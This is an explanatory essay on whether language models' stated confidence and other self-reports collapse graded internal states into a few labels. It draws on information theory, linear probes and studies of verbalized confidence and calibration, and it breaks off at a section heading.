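# Do language models' verbal self-reports turn graded internal states into a few discrete labels?

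## What would it mean for a self-report to quantize an internal state?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by continuing the text it is given. Users can ask it how sure it is of an answer, what it intends, how it "feels", or whether something has just changed in its computation. A self-report is the model's statement, in words or numbers, about its internal state. Some software already uses a model's stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer, and safety researchers would like to ask a model about its aims and get a reliable answer.

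A self-report quantizes an internal state if many different values of that state produce the same report and a higher value never produces a lower report. Engineers use the word quantization for the step that turns many input values into few output values. A digital thermometer does this when it shows 21 degrees for everything between 20.5 and 21.5. The quantities inside a language model vary by degrees, but its answers often fall on a few values. For example, a model may report 90 or 95 percent confidence nearly every time over hundreds of easy and hard questions.

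To show that a model's self-reports quantize an internal state, we have to examine the state as well as count the answers. A model whose answers had nothing to do with its state could produce the same tally of 90s and 95s as one that quantized its state. Examining the state requires knowing how it becomes a printed word.

### From activations to a printed token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. At each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describe the running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions.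 An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms what has arrived at that position:

h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns its final vector h into next-token probabilities by computing softmax(W · LN(h)) (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). LN rescales h, and the matrix W turns the result into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax (*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, 2026). Low temperatures increase the top token's lead in probability. At temperature zero, the model always prints the most probable token,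 which is called greedy decoding.

A model's computation is graded up to and including the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Suppose a model is asked for its confidence, and on one question it gives "90" a probability of 52% and "95" a probability of 48%. On another question the split is 98% to 2%. Greedy decoding prints "90" both times. A researcher who can see the probabilities can still tell the two questions apart, for example by averaging the possible ratings weighted by probability. This expected-value rating is 92.4 for the first question and 90.1 for the second.

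The substantive claim about quantization is that models use far fewer distinctions than the scale allows. Every self-report is trivially discrete, because text consists of tokens chosen from a finite list. This matters little, since rounding to the nearest whole number on a scale from 0 to 100 introduces an error of at most half a point.

Quantization is easy to test in verbalized confidence, the probability or rating a model gives when asked how sure it is. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran models at temperature zero and told them to answer a question, then give their confidence as an integer between two bounds, with the lower meaning "no confidence" and the upper "absolute certainty". A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, so a model that used them all equally often could convey log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, per answer. The reports they collected had between 0.95 and 1.88 bits of variety.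 A yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit, however finely the internal state varies, but that limit comes from the choice of question.

### What a linear probe measures

To compare a report with an internal state, researchers need a measure of the state that does not rely on the model's words. They often use a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning, fits a separate probe at each layer. Each probe multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score depends on how far the activation lies along it. Barez and colleagues state the working assumption behind this method, which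 is that the projection onto a direction approximately measures how strongly a feature is present.

Researchers keep the probe linear because a more complex classifier could compute the answer itself from other information in the activation, and its success would then reveal little about the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present in an activation without being linearly decodable, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. A successful probe needs a control, because with thousands of dimensions even a linear classifier can fit chance patterns in its training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does.

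In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) take a probe reading and a report from the same run of the model. They probe the activation at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model must produce its "Yes" or "No", and record the probabilities of those two words. A disagreement between the two readings therefore cannot come from a difference in the prompt or from luck in sampling, but it could still come from the probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) repeats a standard warning that high probe accuracy does not entail that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

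### Quantizers and the information bound

In signal processing, a quantizer is formally defined by a set of cells and a set of values (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998). The cells divide the whole line of possible inputs without gaps or overlaps, and each cell has one value that represents every input in it. In a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree, the cell from 20.5 to 21.5 has the value 21. Cells can differ in width. A model that prints "80" whenever its internal confidence is below 0.4 and "95" whenever it is above would be a quantizer with two very wide cells.

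Information theory gives a way to say how much such a device throws away. Entropy, written H, measures variety. Lecture notes from NUS, the National University of Singapore, define it as the average number of bits one learns from seeing an outcome, where an outcome of probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable tells about another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives it as

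I(state; report) = H(state) − H(state | report)

The last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once one has the report. The information is the drop in uncertainty.

From these two definitions follows a bound, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves for any case where at least one of the two variables is discrete:

I(state; report) ≤ H(report)

The entropy of a model's reports limits how much information they can carry about its internal state. If a model gives the same answer every time, nobody can learn anything about its state from that answer. Low-entropy reports always carry little information about the state, but high-entropy reports may also carry little, because their variety may have no connection with the state. The information equals the entropy exactly when the state determines the report.

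Tulsiani also proves the data processing inequality, under which later steps in a chain cannot add information about the start if each step depends only on the one before. So if a model reports two different levels of an internal state as "95", a reader cannot distinguish them from that answer alone, by rescaling or any other method.

A continuous internal state has infinite entropy, so any printed report loses infinitely many bits about it. The fraction of information that a report preserves is therefore meaningful only after researchers decide which differences in the state matter, for instance by sorting its values into levels.

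### Three reporters

Suppose a state has eight equally likely levels, which is 3 bits of information. Each level represents a chance that the model's answer is right, from 10% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. Three imaginary reporters each turn the level into a number.

| Reporter | Rule | Entropy of the reports | Information about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prints 80 for the lowest two levels and 95 for the other six | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
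| B | Adds 20 points to every level | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| C | Prints one of eight numbers at random | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Reporter A is the quantizer. It prints "80" a quarter of the time and "95" three quarters of the time, so the entropy of its reports is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or 0.81 bits. Because the state determines the report, all 0.81 bits are information about the state. The other 2.19 of the state's 3 bits are lost, since two levels remain possible after an "80" and six after a "95". If each label covered four levels, the report would carry 1 bit.

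Reporter B is badly calibrated: its stated confidence does not match the share of its answers that are right. When it reports 100, the answer is right 80% of the time. But it still gives different internal levels different reports, so anyone who knows that its reports are 20 points too high can subtract 20 and recover the exact level.

The same repair helps Reporter A much less. Its "95" covers levels that average 55%, and its "80" covers levels that average 15%. Replacing the labels with 55 and 15 would make A perfectly calibrated, but its reports would still carry only 0.81 bits. Calibration and fineness of gradation therefore need separate scores.

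Reporter C prints all eight numbers equally often, so it gets the top score on a count of distinct values. If C draws from the same eight numbers as B, the two produce the same tally, and only a comparison with the state can tell them apart. A milder version of C, which prints the correct level half the time and a random one of the eight otherwise, keeps about 0.78 bits. That is nearly the same as A, although A merges levels and this reporter scrambles them. The number of bits therefore shows how much information is lost, but not whether the levels were merged or scrambled.

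### Telling the faults apart

Five different things can go wrong between a state and a report, and each leaves a different trace.

If a self-report quantizes an internal state, a plot of reports against an internal measure looks like a staircase. The reports stay flat over a range, then jump to the next label in order, and repeating the question gives the same answer. The flat stretches need a further check, because the variation within them might be meaningless. If, among the answers a model rated "95", those with higher internal scores are more often right, then the label has merged cases that differed.

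Saturation means that reports or internal scores pile up at one end of the scale. Reporter A has this problem as well as the first one, since six of its eight levels fall under the top label. Moving the state down, for example with much harder questions, can distinguish the two problems. A reporter that is only saturated gives graded reports again once the state leaves the top of the range, while one with two wide cells drops to its other label and stays there. The internal measure can also saturate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this for token probabilities close to 1 in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. In that case, a report stuck at the top may be accurate.

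Reporter B has a constant bias, which moves every report by the same amount. Detecting it requires more than one measure of agreement. Zhang and colleagues use three: whether the report and the internal score rise and fall together, whether their values are close, and whether reported confidence matches actual accuracy. A constant bias alone does not change the first measure but worsens the second. It also worsens the third if the internal score was calibrated.

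Noise is variation in the report while the internal state stays the same. Researchers can look for it by sampling the same prompt many times, or by rewording the question in ways that should not matter, and can reduce it by averaging the answers. Averaging does nothing for Reporter A, who gives the same answer each time. A little noise can help a quantizer, however. Engineers sometimes add random noise to a signal before rounding it, so that a value near a threshold sometimes rounds up and sometimes rounds down, and the proportion shows where the value was. Sampling a model's confidence repeatedly at a temperature above zero works similarly. The average approaches the expected-value rating, which recovers some of the gradation that greedy decoding discards.

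Substitution is the hardest to recognise. The report follows a variable other than the one it names, such as how familiar a topic is or what an assistant would normally reply. It may be finely graded and may even correlate with the state, if the two usually go together. Because correlation is therefore weak evidence, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this requirement grounding. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for it by concept injection, which adds a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations and then asks the model about its state. The converse check is to remove the state and keep the text. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state into three configurations of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters,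 under three wordings and four strengths. In 35 of the 36 combinations, no reply named pain. In the remaining one, 4 of 120 replies did, compared with 3 of 120 when the model had the text alone, so the injected state had almost no effect on how often replies named pain.

These faults can occur together in real data. Ding and Zhang asked models questions about cause and effect with prompts that contradict everyday knowledge, such as a prompt stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, a linear probe recovered the answer the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" was right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang describe the models' stated answers as reverting to commonsense, which would be substitution, but their figures for individual models support this only in part. A model that followed commonsense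 on every item would score near zero, because the prompts always contradict it. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, answered "Yes" to all 80 items and scored 47.5%, the share of items where "Yes" is right. Their answers did not track commonsense, and because a constant answer has zero entropy, the bound implies that it carries no information about the internal state.

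Even then the information may leave by another door. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same reply on every scorable trial when researchers asked whether anything had changed in its activations. Yet the confidence it attached to that reply separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. (AUROC is here the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen real case and a randomly chosen sham case correctly; 0.5 is guessing.)

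### When the state itself may come in steps

A self-report can quantize an internal state only if that state is graded. If the state is nearly categorical, a report with two labels may be faithful.

There is some evidence that models settle on certain answers abruptly. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They applied the model's output matrix to each layer's activation, as though that layer were the last, and recorded how the four answer options ranked. In the Qwen model, the ranking fluctuated until layer 25 and then mostly held. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 26%, about chance, to 87% across that layer. The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Llama, the option that finally ranked first still had an average rank between 1.4 and 2 just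 after the jump.

This makes a categorical state plausible for the choice of an answer, but it is much weaker evidence about confidence. A ranking discards the distances between scores, so it can stay the same from one question to the next while the top answer's lead varies widely, and a measure of confidence would use that lead. A better test would be to check whether the internal scores for many questions form a few tight clusters, and whether the variation within a cluster predicts anything.

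No study in this field observes the internal state directly, so internal confidence always means a particular measure, taken from output probabilities, repeated samples or hidden activations. Zhang and colleagues don't treat token probabilities as true uncertainty, because these are often miscalibrated. For free-form answers they use semantic entropy, which means sampling several replies, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they scatter. A probe trained on right-or-wrong labels still outputs a continuous score, and some of that smoothness may come from the classifier rather than the model. The probe's direction may also be one of several that matter. When Ding and Zhang pushed activations along their probe's direction, the verbal answers hardly changed, but replacing the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

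The choice of proxy can distort the result in either direction. If the measure is a noisy reading of the state, with noise unrelated to the report, the data processing inequality implies that the report will share less information with the measure than with the state, so the report will look coarser than it is. If the measure and the report both respond to something else, such as the length or topic of the question, they will agree for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Concept injection avoids part of this problem because the experimenter sets the strength of the added vector and therefore knows one graded quantity exactly. How later layers process that vector must still be measured by proxy.

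## How many different confidence values do models use?

Researchers can count the labels in a model's self-reports from its answers alone, without measuring its internal state. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) published an early count for models up to GPT-4 in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* On school mathematics problems, most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. The researchers suggested that the models imitate how people write about confidence.

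Dai and Wang experimented with the confidence scale itself. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models (Maverick and Scout) and two Qwen3 models with 235 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (which covers 57 academic subjects), 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). The prompt did not ask the models to explain their confidence. At temperature zero, a model's 3,136 reports on one scale differ only because the questions differ.

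| Model | Most common report | Its share | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Published entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 |

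The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. The middle 90% of each model's reports fell within a range only 7 to 12 points wide.

Small models' reports can cluster even more heavily near the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95 or higher, and two of the models never reported a value below 50. Most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

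A single label can cover groups of answers with different accuracy. When GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of 95 in Dai and Wang's study, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA. If its reports had differed from its accuracy by a constant amount, it would have reported a different number for each group. But its internal confidence may be no lower on TruthfulQA questions, and only a comparison of its reports with that internal confidence could show whether it is.

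### What the tally allows a report to convey

A model's confidence reports can't carry more information than their entropy. Based on the published entropies, Gemini's reports can carry at most about as much information as those of a model that uses two values equally often, and Maverick's at most as much as those of a model that uses between three and four values equally often.

If the shares in the table are right, these entropies can't be. Of Gemini's reports, 68.4% are 100, 23.7% are one of the next two values, and 7.9% are something else. Those three groups alone have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and the entropy of the full distribution can't be lower, because grouping values never increases entropy. From the shares and the numbers of distinct values, I get a range of about 1.4 to 3.0 bits across the six models.

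 The cap is therefore higher than published, but still under half of the 6.66 bits the scale has room for.

A low cap on the information in a model's reports matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right. GPT-5.2 got 81% of its answers right, which leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty about whether any one of them is right, and its reports can carry that much information on either calculation. The AUROC of the reports ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, so a few coarse labels still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. The labels lose finer distinctions, such as that between a 70% and an 80% chance of being right.

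### meta-d′ and the M-ratio

To compare scales, Dai and Wang rely mainly on a measure from the psychology of perception. Suppose a listener has to say on each trial whether a faint tone was present. The hit rate is the share of tone trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of silent trials that get one. The listener's sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2. A listener who says "yes" equally often with and without a tone has a d′ of zero.

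The listener also rates how sure they are of each answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information available for the decision, while 0.5 means they are only as good as those of an ideal observer with half the listener's sensitivity.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain why a good metacognition score does not require many confidence labels. A subject who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one separates right from wrong perfectly, despite being terribly calibrated. They tested three models on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point confidence scale, yet every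 M-ratio in the study was above 0.5.

The measure suits those tasks better than it suits Dai and Wang's. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that it is strictly limited to choices between two alternatives. MMLU offers four options, and GSM8K requires a number. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often confidence exceeds a threshold for right answers and for wrong ones.

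Cacioli (2026) objects to this kind of calculation in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, although an earlier version of the paper used it. If both quantities come from the same table of correctness against confidence, their ratio stays near 1 by construction, and its variation reflects the shape of the confidence distributions. In Cacioli's data, the models' M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of that shape. Dai and Wang's ratios range from 0.62 to 0.92, so something other than the construction lowers them, but it is hard to say what.

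The objection concerns the tasks more than the measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found no alternative that clearly outperforms the M-ratio in research on people. For open-ended questions, Cacioli uses the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

This works for any type of question. Dai and Wang do not report it, so AUROC is the safer guide to their baseline results.

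### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang first varied the number of values, always starting from zero. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because their four open-weight models all use a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The averages over seven models were:

| Scale | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
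| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale. Compared with the 0–100 scale, M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Maverick. The six main models' answer accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across the scales.

GPT-5.2 and Maverick gave more varied confidence reports on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, although it has only about a fifth as many numbers. On MMLU, the published entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, and Maverick's rose from 1.95 to 3.02. The handful of labels that models use on the standard 0–100 scale is therefore not a fixed limit on what they can express.

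It is less clear whether the extra variety carries information, because the M-ratio is a poor test of this. Dai and Wang divide reports into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale, which reduces every scale to two categories. The high group also differs between scales. With the cut at 90%, it contains 91 to 100 on the standard scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only the top value on the two shortest scales. Part of the peak at 0–20 may come from where the numbers a model reports most often fall relative to the cut.

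The second experiment kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom, which still meant "no confidence", to 20, 40 or 60. Raising it to 20 made no significant difference. Raising it to 60 lowered the M-ratio in every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 in Qwen3-30B.

The models changed their reports in response to the new bound. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the standard scale, but only 7.2% of the 60–100 scale, or roughly three points. The share would have stayed at 12.4% if the model had converted its confidence faithfully to the new scale, and would have risen to about 31% if it had kept printing the same numbers. GPT-5.2 therefore narrowed the spread of its reports more than the change of scale required.

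Irregular ranges weakened the models' preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On the ranges 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, multiples of five made up 68% to 83% of reports, compared with 89% to 97% on the standard scale. About a fifth of the whole numbers in each of these ranges are multiples of five. The M-ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.10.

Models had much more difficulty keeping to a range of 3–38. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of reports, but 8.6% to 21.2% of reports fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width. Those reports failed to follow the instruction, so the low M-ratios here (0.40 to 0.72) are weak evidence about coarse reporting. Lowering the top of the range from 100 to 97 reduced the M-ratio by 0.02 in every model, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor.

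Greedy decoding does not explain these patterns. Dai and Wang repeated the MMLU test with GPT-5.2 and Maverick at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. At temperature 1, multiples of five still made up 88.1% of GPT-5.2's reports on the standard scale (down from 94.2%) and 81.4% of Maverick's (down from 88.7%). The advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Maverick. It also stayed at 0.03 when they told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster or reversed the meaning of the endpoints.

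### Does token frequency explain the round numbers?

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Round numbers are common in text, so on this account their tokens start with an advantage. To test this, they examined the most probable tokens where Maverick and Qwen3-235B print their confidence. Multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the top tokens' probability on the standard scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on the 0–20 scale. These probabilities correlated with the share of round numbers in the printed reports at 0.93 and 0.91.

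The preference therefore exists before the model prints anything, although the probabilities of the digits may still be more finely graded than the printed number. The correlation is little evidence of what caused the preference, because under greedy decoding the two measurements would agree whatever the cause. Dai and Wang did not count how often numbers appear in a training corpus or train models on text with different counts.

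Token frequency is consistent with the preference persisting at higher temperatures and with unusual ranges, but it fits other results less well. Frequency alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 favours 95, Maverick 90 and Gemini 100, or why all three use 10, 20 and 50 so little. The relevant frequency would have to be how often people write each number when stating their confidence, which is close to Xiong and colleagues' proposal that models imitate people. Frequency also doesn't predict that reports will cluster when the bottom of the scale rises.

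Rounding conventions are a rival explanation. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people treat multiples of five as approximate and use them when they do not know or need the exact value. A model that had learned this convention might print 90 because 87 would imply too much precision. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) names a third factor, the way a model splits numerals into tokens. A model that writes 95 digit by digit has to choose the 9 before the 5. The scale experiments do not separate these three explanations.

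### Comparison with human raters

People round at least as heavily as models do. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, people rated their own health from 0 to 100, and 98% of the ratings were multiples of 5 (89% ended in 0 and 9% in 5). None of Dai and Wang's six models rounded that often on the standard scale. The most common range for the human ratings was 71 to 80, with a tail of lower scores. Health and confidence are different things to rate, but the comparison suggests that models differ from people more in keeping to a narrow range near the top of the scale than in rounding.

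Dai and Wang also compare the best number of categories for people, which they cite as 5 to 7, with the 21 values of their 0–20 scale. They take the difference as a sign that models are limited by token frequencies rather than by mental effort, as people are. One of the two studies they cite for the human figure found a higher number. In Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), 149 people rated a shop or restaurant on scales of different lengths, and most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86 to 0.89 with two to four categories, peaked at 0.94 with eight and nine, and was 0.90 with 101.

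A newer study weakens the contrast further. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, studied 3,434 school pupils who filled in a career-interest questionnaire in one of ten response formats. Extra options helped less after seven or eight, but the 101-point and continuous scales had the highest reliability.

The 21 values for models and the 5 to 7 for people also come from measuring different things. Preston and Colman's main test of reliability is whether people give the same ratings when asked again. A model at temperature zero should pass that test on any scale, even if it always prints 95.

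### Why calibration error becomes unstable

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual calibration score, divides the confidence scale into bins. In each bin it compares average confidence with the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of reports n:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Empty bins add nothing to the ECE, so when a model uses only a few confidence values, its ECE depends heavily on which of them share a bin. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for half its answers and gets 95% of those right, and reports 95% for the other half and gets 85% right. With ten bins, both values can fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 92.5% and accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is 0.025. With twenty bins, the two values fall in separate bins, where confidence and accuracy differ by 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.075. Ten bins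 also give 0.075 if the software assigns a confidence of exactly 90% to the bin below.

Dai and Wang found the same effect in real reports. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, going from ten bins to twenty raised the ECE from 0.082 to 0.102, a 24% increase, although they give the variation as about 13% in their text. Using ten bins with equal numbers of reports, instead of equal widths, lowered the ECE from 0.082 to 0.051. On the 0–20 scale, the two methods gave similar values, 0.054 and 0.048. Because so few labels are in use, researchers could avoid the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each label.

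Even with better binning, a model can score well on ECE by reporting the same confidence every time. In one test by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and reported 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was only 0.064, although its confidence reports could not help anyone find the wrong answers.

### Words as labels

Models can also express confidence in phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", which form a coarse scale. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven such phrases. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which models placed at about 51 and people at about 37. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions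 of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found a similar order in earlier models, but those models used fewer distinct numbers than people did.

A second experiment by Petridis and colleagues measured how much a number changes when a model converts it to words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase stood for. A model might turn 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then turn that phrase into 35, an error of 8 points. Each model did 150 of these conversions from 30 randomly drawn numbers.

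A model that returns only k different numbers cannot avoid some of this error. The error is smallest when the model divides the scale into k equal cells and returns the middle of each. The cells are 100/k wide, and a random point lies on average a quarter of a cell from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k. For example, a model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25. Dividing 25 by a model's actual average error gives the number of equal cells at which a perfectly consistent scale would have the same error.

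| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error | Equal steps with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 | 2.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | Below 1 |

Even the best model did no better than a perfect scale with five or six steps. Four of the 19 did worse than a constant answer of 50, and Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The number of different values a model gives is a poor measure of how fine its scale is, because inconsistent answers raise the count. Gemma4 8B returned 20 different numbers, more than GPT-5.5, but it also often chose different phrases for the same input.

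The prompt supplied the starting number in this experiment, so the errors measure the precision lost in putting a number into words, not how well the model knows its own confidence. A model that reports its own confidence in words loses this precision in addition to any it lost before choosing a phrase. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with a fixed list of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the accuracy of five of the seven small models fell below 5%. The prompt had disrupted the answers themselves, so this result doesn't show whether a better-worded list would work.

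When a model chooses its own phrases, the stronger ones may not even correspond to higher probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases from GPT-4o's answers to science questions with a mean probability for each. "Pretty sure" has a value of 1.000 and "almost certain" only 0.677. Labels do not quantize confidence if they are out of order. However, the evidence is thin. Five unrelated phrases in the list share the value 0.355, which suggests that some of the averages come from very few answers.

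## Does stated confidence follow internal confidence?

A model that uses only a few confidence labels may still give higher ones when its internal confidence is higher. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's stated confidence on each question with an internal measure of its confidence. Zhang and colleagues did so for 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. The classification tasks ranged from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to answering MMLU questions, and each had at most 200 questions.

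Each model answered and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. For classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence as the probability of the option the model chose, calculated by applying a softmax to the logits of the answer options alone. They correlated the ratings with these probabilities across questions for each combination of model, task and prompt. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. At that level, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

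Averaging makes the agreement look stronger. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination, the means correlated at 0.48. Much of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, score higher on both measures than base models, which have only had pretraining. The means correlated at 0.26 among base models and at −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Software that withholds doubtful answers depends on agreement on individual questions, so the question-level correlation of 0.135 is more relevant.

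### Three kinds of agreement

Zhang and colleagues score how well stated and internal confidence rise and fall together (association), how close their values are, and how well calibrated each is. These scores can disagree even without a constant bias. Suppose a model's internal confidence is always between 0.95 and 1, and it reports 9 or 10 out of 10 at random. Its stated and internal confidence are always close but have no association. If the model gets 60% of its answers right, both are also badly calibrated.

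Whether base or instruction-tuned models do better also depends on the score. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation (0.172 against 0.118, a difference just short of statistical significance), but their ratings were further from their internal confidence and their calibration error was higher (0.287 against 0.191).

Stated confidence can also correlate with answer probabilities for reasons other than self-knowledge. In one task, models had to pick the humorous misspelling of a film or band name. Their accuracy was fairly low, yet their confidence ratings followed their answer probabilities unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both measures may have tracked how familiar each spelling looked.

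### How low a correlation can coarse labels produce?

Zhang and colleagues interpret stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same rating. Their main evidence is a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, in which more widely spread ratings correlated more strongly with internal confidence. For example, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 in its Qwen3 successor. Across the two generations, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Although more widely spread ratings followed the order of internal confidence better, they were further from its actual level.

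A small voting experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by one of three confidence labels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a 0–10 rating raised it to 78.3%. The finer scale may have carried more information, but it also allowed more unequal weights. The labels counted as 3, 2 and 1, so an "uncertain" answer still had a third of the weight of an answer with the top label.

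The observed correlation is low enough to suggest that merging states is not the whole problem, since a lossy channel can also scramble them. The imaginary Reporter A has only two labels for eight levels, but when its internal state is evenly spread, its reports still correlate with that state at 0.76, more than five times the observed average. Noise or substitution could lower the correlation further, and so could an internal measure that is bunched at one end.

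### When internal confidence sits near 1

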